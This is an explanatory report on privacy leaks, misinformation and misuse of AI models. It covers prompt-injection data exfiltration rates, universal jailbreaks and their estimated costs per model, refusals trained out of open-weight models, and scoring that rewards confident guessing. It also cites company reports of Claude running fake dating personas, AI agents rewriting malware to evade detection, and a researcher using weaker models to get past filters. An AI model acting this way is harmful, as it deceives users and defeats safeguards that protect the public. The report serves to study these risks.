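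Users could view about 20% fewer details than the products had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five products still revealed something, including details about health and self-harm. Pasting in text that happened to contain a word such as "remember" made some products store more sensitive information. When Gemini sent emails in one test, 31.9% of the stored details leaked to the recipient. The email test covered only one product, and two invented people can't represent all users. Still, the failures after deletion are worrying because they occurred in every product.

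Stored chats also make inference easier. A user might mention a clinic in one conversation and an appointment date in another, without connecting them to a particular person. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested whether agents would disclose facts pieced together in this way. The disclosure rate was 22.9% with the full chat history, and 13.9% and 11.1% with two memory systems that retrieved only some of the records.

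Some evidence suggests that newer models reveal less of the private information they have. In a 2023 test that Mireshghallah and Li describe, ChatGPT inappropriately revealed private information 57% of the time and GPT-4 39% of the time. Google tested whether prompt injection could make its models send sensitive information to an attacker. Depending on the type of attack, the attempts succeeded in 88% to 99% of scenarios against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 31% to 64% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trend isn't uniform, since one attack worked better on Gemini 2.0 Flash than on its predecessor. Chatbots in 2023 also had far less information to leak, because they usually didn't retain any from one conversation to the next.

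### Does research dwell too much on memorisation?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers spend too much effort on memorised training text and too little on more pressing threats. They collected 1,322 papers on AI privacy published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and sorted them by the kind of incident each addresses.

| Type of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Models reproduce training data | 48.4% |
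| Chats leak through the company or its policies | 43.6% |
| Models infer personal traits | 5.8% |
| Agents and connected tools leak data | 2.0% |
| Models gather scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% |

The imbalance is large, but the smallest shares are uncertain. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and its labels matched a human's on 96% of a sample of 50. If it misfiled 4% of all the papers, about 53 would be in the wrong category, which is more than the roughly 29 papers in the last two categories combined. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where some privacy research appears, and it may have missed work that treats prompt injection as a security problem.

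The second-largest category also complicates the argument, because its papers are about protecting chats, which Mireshghallah and Li consider important. But they object that most of the proposed solutions, such as computing on encrypted text, don't suit an industry that collects chats centrally.

Mireshghallah and Li's claim that memorisation of pretraining text is "overrated" as a threat fits Google's results for personal data. The book study, which came out after their paper, shows that commercial models can reproduce far more text than many people expected, but this matters more for copyright than for the privacy of ordinary people. They also accept that fine-tuning on private records is a real danger. They are probably right that inference and leaks by agents deserve a larger share of the research. Counting papers can't show how large that share should be, because it doesn't measure how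 many people each problem hurts.

### Which defences work

Removing duplicates from the training text reduces memorisation, because repetition is one of its main causes. It doesn't stop a model from inferring someone's diagnosis or a company from storing users' chats.

Developers can also filter personal details out of the training text, as Google did for Gemma. This works best for details with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that removing identifiers reduces leaks from fine-tuned models but may not stop them, and that context can still reveal personal traits. Output filters are a useful second layer, but the book study got past them hundreds of times in a row.

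Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that the process is almost equally likely to produce the same model with or without any one record. This mathematically limits what anyone can learn about that record from the model. Ha and colleagues think mainstream developers are unlikely to adopt it because it makes models less accurate and training more expensive. It also protects individual records rather than facts, so if a home address appears on forty pages, hiding each page's influence may not be enough to protect it.

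Information that a model has memorised is hard to remove. Methods for making models "unlearn" a fact often only suppress it, and attackers can recover it by rephrasing the question or training the model a little more. Ha and colleagues instead train the model to associate a person with a false birthday or address. About ten made-up examples were enough to stop the models they tested from giving the real detail. But the model then states a falsehood about a real person, and the researchers acknowledge that somebody could use the same method to plant harmful lies.

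The most reliable way to protect stored chats is to keep less of them. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that storing short summaries instead of full conversations reduced extraction from memory by about 60% and made personalisation only slightly worse. Deletion also has to cover the summaries. In the same tests, deleting only the original chats left traces that disappeared once the summaries were deleted too. People can also run a small model on their own device to remove personal details before sending a message.

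Inference is the hardest to prevent because there is often no secret record to delete. The clues are in posts that people chose to make public, and the identifying details are often what makes the posts worth reading. A developer could train its model to refuse to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues split the job into summarising, searching and ranking, which people ask models to do every day for harmless reasons. Forums can limit how quickly outsiders download posts, which would slow a large attack but probably not a search for one person.

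The law has a similar difficulty with private information that is inferred rather than disclosed. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the illness. A chatbot that remembers the cancer helps fill in the insurance form. It leaves out the cancer but mentions regular hospital visits and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. The insurer never sees the chats and nobody has broken a rule, so a regulator has no single disclosure to forbid.

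## Do newer models still spread false information?

A chatbot can make up a falsehood and present it as fact, which is called hallucinating, or it can repeat a falsehood it found online. Newer models recall facts better than older ones. But they decline fewer questions about the news, and because they now search the web, they have more chances to repeat other people's falsehoods.

### Why models make things up

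*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to both pretraining and the tests that developers use afterwards. To write only true statements, a model would have to distinguish them from false ones, and sometimes it can't. Suppose its training text gives Einstein's birthday on thousands of pages but a local councillor's on only one. "The councillor was born on 3 March" and "The councillor was born on 7 June" are equally good English, and the model has little basis for choosing the correct date.

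*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that models which predict text well should make some things up even under ideal conditions. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose it gives each of ten possible birthdays for the councillor a probability of 10%. Even if those probabilities are calibrated, a model that picks one of the dates at random will be wrong nine times out of ten.

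A model in this position could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that testing discourages this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If *p* is the probability that the model's best guess is right, its expected score is

guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore pays whenever there is any chance of being right, as it does for a student in an exam without negative marking. If a wrong answer instead costs *k* points, the expected score for a guess becomes

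*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only when it is more than 75% sure.

| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
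| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose two models both answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. For the other 400, the first model answers "I don't know," while the second guesses and gets 40 right. Without a penalty for false answers, the second model scores 640 points to the first's 600, despite giving 360 false answers. Deducting a point for each false answer would lower its score to 280 and leave the first model's at 600. The usual rankings have no such penalty, so a company that wants to top them has a reason to release the model that guesses.

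*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests used to rank models, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Post-training can also encourage false answers if it rewards confident, detailed answers whether or not they are correct.

Kalai and colleagues want the organisations behind the leading tests to change their scoring. They think adding more hallucination tests would do less good, since developers would still compete on the old ones. They explain why guessing persists, but they don't show how many hallucinations a new scoring system would prevent. Penalties also work only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overconfident. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. A model that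 assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time would still answer, because its expected score at 90% accuracy would be a gain of 0.6 points per question. It would actually lose 0.6 points per question on average.

### Errors among all questions and among answered ones

A developer can reduce a model's errors by making it more accurate or by making it decline more questions. Suppose an older model answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 300 wrong. A newer one declines 500 and gets 150 of the others wrong. Two error rates describe the change:

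errors among all questions = wrong answers ÷ all questions

errors among answered questions = wrong answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

The new model answers 15% of all questions wrongly, down from 30%, but 30% of the answers it gives are still wrong. It produces half as many falsehoods, but users have no more reason to believe the answers they get.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models have improved on general knowledge, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from accuracy and how much from caution. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the finding by Bengio and colleagues that models had become better at recalling facts since 2025, although even leading ones still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. OpenAI's hallucination scores for GPT-6 Astra are of little help because the company did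 not give the number of questions.

The two error rates are easier to tell apart for news questions, because the rating company NewsGuard counts refusals separately from false answers.

### NewsGuard's audits

For each audit, NewsGuard's analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and give each chatbot three prompts per claim, or 30 in total. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, one prompt asks neutrally about the claim, one assumes it is true, and one imitates a bad actor who wants help spreading it. Analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the falsehood counts as misinformation even if it also urges caution.

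NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (September 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero. Among only the prompts that the chatbots answered, the rate of false claims rose less, from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%.

The chatbots improved if non-responses count as failures. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that this broader rate had fallen from 49% to 35%, but wrote in the subheading that the average "fail rate" had doubled. A year earlier, NewsGuard had used the broader rate in *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) to describe progress from the previous month.

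Which measure is more useful depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues can account for this by giving a debunk one point, a non-response zero, and a falsehood a penalty that we choose. With no penalty, the chatbots' score per 100 prompts rose from 51 to 65. With a one-point penalty, it fell slightly, from 33 to 30, and with a three-point penalty, it fell from −3 to −40. Someone who would check another source after a refusal but believe a false answer was probably better off with the chatbots of 2024.

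The comparison also depends heavily on its starting month. The table gives results from nine audits, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| NewsGuard audit | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks | All failures | False among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 59% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 38% | 23% |
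| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 44% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 62% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 40% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

When NewsGuard (2024) launched the audits in July 2024, 42% of the answers that chatbots gave were false, a higher share than in August 2025. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) has the worst result in the table, and if the anniversary comparison had started there, the headline rate would have fallen from 40% to 35%. Starting from July 2024, it would have risen only from 30% to 35%. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, about 34% of answers were false across the six audits from 2024, compared with 29% across the three from 2025. The 2025 audits cover only part of the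 year, so they don't prove that chatbots got better, but the series as a whole gives little support to the idea that they became twice as bad.

The rise did not continue in January 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots, below the August 2025 figure and about the same as in June 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) describes another audit, which tested 11 chatbots on ten claims, but the public summary gives no rate.

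### Why the rates vary so much

An audit of ten chatbots produces 300 responses, but they concern only ten false claims. If every chatbot repeats one of these claims every time, it adds ten percentage points to the rate. Replacing two claims that are easy to reject with two very convincing ones could therefore account for the whole increase between August 2024 and August 2025.

Some false claims are much harder for chatbots to recognise than others. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a rumour from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Social media users shared a screenshot that seemed to show a Chinese cargo plane flying secretly to Iran. The airline denied it, and flight-tracking records showed no such flight, but the *Telegraph* and an Australian news site had already published the story. When NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, six repeated the claim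 as fact. NewsGuard gives the Australian site a perfect trust score, so a chatbot could have relied on a top-rated source and still been wrong.

The false-claim rate then fell from 28% in June to 20% in July. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), this may have been because July had fewer fast-moving stories. In August it rose to 35%. Monthly swings this large make it hard to attribute a change between any two months to better or worse models.

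The results for individual chatbots are even less certain, since each comes from 30 prompts. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time in August 2025 and Gemini 16.67% of the time, a difference of two responses.

The rates are also a poor guide to what ordinary users see because they include prompts from imaginary bad actors. According to the American broadcaster VOA, these prompts produced about 70% of the repeated falsehoods in 2024. If that share applied to the August 2024 audit, the chatbots repeated false claims in about 38 of the 100 responses to bad actors and about 16 of the 200 other responses (8%). NewsGuard defends the harder prompts in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by pointing out that some people do approach chatbots with an agenda. That is a good reason to test for deliberate disinformation, but when the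 results are combined with those from honest questions in one percentage, readers can't tell which of the two changed.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells testing services to AI companies, licenses its database of false claims to them, and advertises that its testing reduces failures by two thirds or more. A high failure rate helps sell these products. The figures may still be accurate, as NewsGuard publishes its scoring rules and reported the low rate of July 2025 along with the high ones. But its choice of ten claims affects the result so much that an audit by someone else, with different questions, is valuable.

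### What journalists found

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants with questions that audiences had asked. In the first round, in December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four products in 14 languages and evaluated 2,709 responses to 30 core questions.

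EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found that 45% of responses in this larger round had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of responses.

The fairest comparison over time uses only the BBC's own results, from 362 responses in the first round and 237 in the second.

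| Share of BBC responses with significant problems | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

Chance alone would produce an overall improvement this large less than one time in a thousand. The change in accuracy is less certain, because chance would produce a gap of six points or more about one time in ten. Both calculations somewhat overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every response as independent, even though several chatbots answered each question.

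Most of the improvement in accuracy came from Gemini, whose rate of significant errors fell from 46% to 25%. Copilot also improved, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. The BBC had switched from paid or business versions of some products to free ones, which may have made the progress look smaller than it was.

The results also depended on the choice of questions. When asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, chatbots gave answers with a significant problem other than sourcing 48% of the time, compared with 9% when asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Chatbots did especially badly when facts had recently changed. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had replaced him. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death.

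Responses also still contained invented details. Of those with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included statements attributed to the city council and a trade union that the journalists could not find anywhere.

The broadcasters have an interest in this debate because chatbots use their work and may take away their readers. The EBU is also pressing AI companies for more control over how those companies use news. Journalists may therefore have marked harshly. But they would probably have done so in both rounds, so this is a better reason to doubt the 37% than to doubt that the figure fell.

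### Tests from 2026

NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July 2026 and compared them with search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their supporters. The researchers asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot corrected the false claim.

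On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this standard, which, if anything, favors search engines, because a page with one good link among several bad ones counted as a success even though a reader might click on a bad one.

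The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Overall, they debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk them more than half the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and links. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France shows why NPR did not give full credit for such context. It attributed an invented story to a real French magazine and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

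NPR's result of three quarters doesn't show that chatbots had improved since August 2025, when they debunked 65% of NewsGuard's claims, because the two tests differed. Unlike NewsGuard, NPR used no prompts from bad actors. Some of NPR's false stories were also months old, which gave fact-checkers time to publish corrections, whereas NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. It was more common for them to present out-of-date rules as current, or to describe rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied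 everywhere. An audit of viral falsehoods may never detect such mistakes, but they could lead someone to miss a benefit. Some answers also changed from one day to the next, which a test that asks each question once can't detect.

Full Fact (2026) separately analysed fake images and false claims circulating online and found that several models gave misinformation even after it had published its fact checks. A correction on the web helps only if the chatbot finds it and gives it enough weight.

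A stricter test looks for any false statement in an answer. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one in 25% of Gemini's answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Many of the errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars. Others were more serious, such as Gemini's claim that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to see the data behind the study, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

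Claude had the lowest error rate in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit and one of the highest here, but the two tests used different versions of Claude, different questions and different definitions of an error. If each statement has a 98% chance of being true, an answer with 20 statements will contain at least one falsehood about a third of the time, even if it correctly rejects the false story the user asked about. Long answers therefore do badly when any falsehood counts as an error, although a reader who wanted only the main point may not have been misled.

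English-language tests also miss some problems. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on news from six of the BBC's regional services and found that they performed worse in Hindi. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia ranked first, even though only one of the six services publishes in English. Government control of the press can also affect chatbots' answers. NPR describes research in which models answered questions about China's leaders more positively in Chinese than in English.

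### How much does web search explain?

NewsGuard attributes the rise in false claims to web search. In 2024, chatbots often replied that their training had ended before the event a user asked about. Search let them answer, but they might find a propaganda site. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that some chatbots confused established publications with Russian imitations.

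This explanation could account for the increase even if the models got no worse. Suppose that, out of every 100 prompts in August 2025, the chatbots handled the ones they used to answer exactly as before, giving 18 false answers. To reach 35, they would have had to give false answers to 17 of the 31 prompts they used to decline, or about 55%. That is plausible, since they presumably declined many of those prompts because they lacked reliable information. The calculation is hypothetical because the two audits used different claims.

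Perplexity fits the explanation less well. It was built around web search from the start, yet The Decoder reports that it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of the claims a year later. Harder claims, worse web pages or other changes to the product must therefore have played a part.

Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more errors. The four chatbots the BBC tested declined 13 questions in the first round and one in the second, while their answers improved. Most questions people ask about the news do not involve a planted falsehood, and an up-to-date article usually helps a chatbot answer them. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds, and its sourcing improved although its accuracy did not. The better sourcing therefore probably came from changes to the product or to GPT-4o itself, not from a new model generation.

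Bad sources cause some of the remaining errors. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving models a collection of checked evidence, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

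Better sources would not be enough to prevent false statements. In Forum AI's test, Claude had the best average source quality of any chatbot but still made a false statement in four answers out of ten. Some errors must arise after the search, when the model misreads a page, mixes up two dates or fills a gap with a guess. Newer models could make fewer of these errors even if the web stayed the same. Researchers would need to give old and new models the same questions, with search on and off, to find out how much the models have improved. NewsGuard, the EBU and NPR all tested finished products, so their results can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of its search tool.

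On the available evidence, web search probably explains most of the fall in refusals and much of the change in accuracy. Search makes answers more accurate on settled facts and well-covered stories, but less accurate in the first hours or days of a story, when false reports outnumber corrections.

More people are also exposed to the errors. The EBU cites a survey of 48 countries in which 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants for news every week in 2025. In BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. But people who stop using chatbots don't necessarily get better information elsewhere. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had people research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the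 improvement was almost exactly the same in each group.

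## Has it become harder to misuse the models?

Misuse means using a model to do harm on purpose, for example to run scams, spread disinformation, break into computers, or plan biological or chemical attacks.

The danger of misuse depends partly on how much more harm a person could do with the model's full help than without it, and partly on how hard the model's safeguards are to defeat. A company can change one without the other, by putting the same filters around a much more capable model or better filters around the same model. If newer models refuse more reliably but give far more help to anyone who gets past the refusals, they are harder to misuse but not necessarily less dangerous.

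### How much more a model can help

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes fast growth in abilities that could help an attacker. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with relevant PhDs scored 38%. Models scored lower than these experts in 2022, passed them in 2024, and by 2025 scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' score. Chemistry scores were catching up.

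Because answering questions is a long way from making a weapon, AISI also asked people without a science background to write a plan for a virology procedure. The odds of a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for people who used a leading model as for people who had only the internet. Suppose 20 in 100 people with only the internet succeeded. Their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 for people with the model, which means about 54 in 100 would succeed. The study's margin of error would put that figure between 41 and 66.

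A person with a good plan still has to carry it out in a laboratory. AISI says that novices with access to a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But determined people may both ask more questions and do better work, so this pattern doesn't show how much the model contributed.

Models' hacking ability has also grown quickly. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks that UK AISI considers suitable for an apprentice. Two years later, the best models completed half, and one had solved tasks that usually require ten years of experience. The length of the tasks models could complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. In 2026, AISI reported that this length was doubling every few months and that the pace was increasing.

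Fraud and disinformation require less capable models. When GPT-3 was new, human raters already had trouble telling fake news written by a model from fake news written by people. Since then, the main changes have been that models can produce more of this material, write it in more languages, and run much of an operation themselves.

### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

AISI also has experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. They found one for every system they tested, and the information they extracted was nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

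However, some systems took much longer to break. AISI compared the protections against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, which AISI describes as a roughly fortyfold increase.

This is strong evidence that safeguards can improve, but it covers only one pair of systems and one type of request. AISI does not name the systems or say whether the same company made both, so some of the difference may be between companies rather than between model generations. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's willingness to answer doesn't necessarily create a risk, because the answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

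Protection against other kinds of misuse is often much weaker. In a talk, the AISI researcher Xander Davies gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). AISI attributes such gaps partly to companies building extra monitoring only for biology. Requests that rarely have a harmless purpose are also easier to block. Hacking requests are harder to filter because security engineers look for the same flaws as criminals in order to fix them.

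More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. In a straight-line fit, the test scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). According to AISI, the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more. Resistance can also fall from one version to the next, as it did while OpenAI was developing GPT-6.2 Astra.

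The differences between companies are very large. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically generates attacks, sent several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

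| Model | Company | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all areas tested; $24 for hacking alone |

An attacker would therefore have to spend at least 240 times as much on the best-defended models as on Grok 4.5. A cost of $14,000 would put off most people acting on impulse, but it would not stop a government or a successful criminal gang. The attacker also pays only once and can reuse the jailbreak until the company notices and fixes the weakness.

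These costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's involvement increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The threshold of three quarters also makes the models look safer than they would be against somebody who needs only one answer, because an attack that worked on 70% of requests would not count.

AISI broke every system it tested, and FAR.AI later failed to break two models in 2026. This difference doesn't prove that safeguards have improved, because AISI's experts worked on their attacks by hand, sometimes for many hours. FAR.AI also tested only one model from each company, so its results show how uneven protection is at one time. The weak results are hard to blame on a lack of known solutions, because FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found and that other developers use them.

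### Models that anyone can download

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the company running the model on its own computers, where it can block a request, ban an account or quickly fix a weakness. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter the trained parameters. They can then switch off any filters around the model and cheaply train away its refusals. The developer can't take the model back or see what people ask it. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

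In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to NIST, the American standards agency, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. However, in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached only step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that on 41 especially hard tasks involving flaws in software that Chrome uses, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so their scores measure ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

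If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill in the first place. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
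| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot AI was trying to increase. Another is that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so the cuts probably didn't remove what Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking.

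Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one did not. The practical benefit is smaller, since an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead. Someone could also train the missing skill back into K3.1 Pro, although further training of a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters is expensive.

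### What people have actually done

Test results show what an attacker could do, but the evidence of actual misuse comes mostly from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned.

The largest fraud operation in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters and talked to at least 25,000 people, although the operators advertised the service as fully human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, roughly 94 per person, and the operators paid real people to handle video calls. A single conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users mentioned a serious illness. Anthropic does not report how much money the users lost. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious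 uses of our models* (2026) reports that other scammers used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs of a non-native speaker.

Hacking cases show larger changes in what a small group can do. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 (67.3%) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they coordinate AI systems and tools rather than for their technical skill.

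Anthropic's September report describes a Russian spying operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. In a separate extortion case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Safeguards hindered some attackers. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building surveillance tools, but it refused less consistently when the purpose of a request was less obvious.

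Disinformation campaigns have produced a lot of text, often with little sign that anybody believed it. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines, and Anthropic found no evidence that they reached people beyond the channels that posted them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns whose posts mostly got little or no response. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for one of the campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate operation that also seems to have had a relatively small audience.

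The campaigns that spread further relied on people or established outlets. Russian state media published material that Claude had helped write, so the people behind it didn't need to find an audience. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. OpenAI rated the group 5 on a scale of how far a campaign spreads to the wider public, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to its superiors. Local staff who did not know they were working for Russians produced much of what the centre published, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.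 Being able to generate text easily doesn't seem to be enough to make a campaign successful.

Evidence of biological misuse is the thinnest and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic describes five cases of scientists whose work could lead to treatments or to weapons, and does not say that any of them meant harm. In one, its filter blocked a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on stronger ones blocked such work. The weaker models mostly helped with routine tasks. But Opus 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took about an hour to write a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

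### Do better safeguards make up for greater capability?

The expected number of successful attacks that a model adds can be written as

added attacks = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × increase in the chance of success

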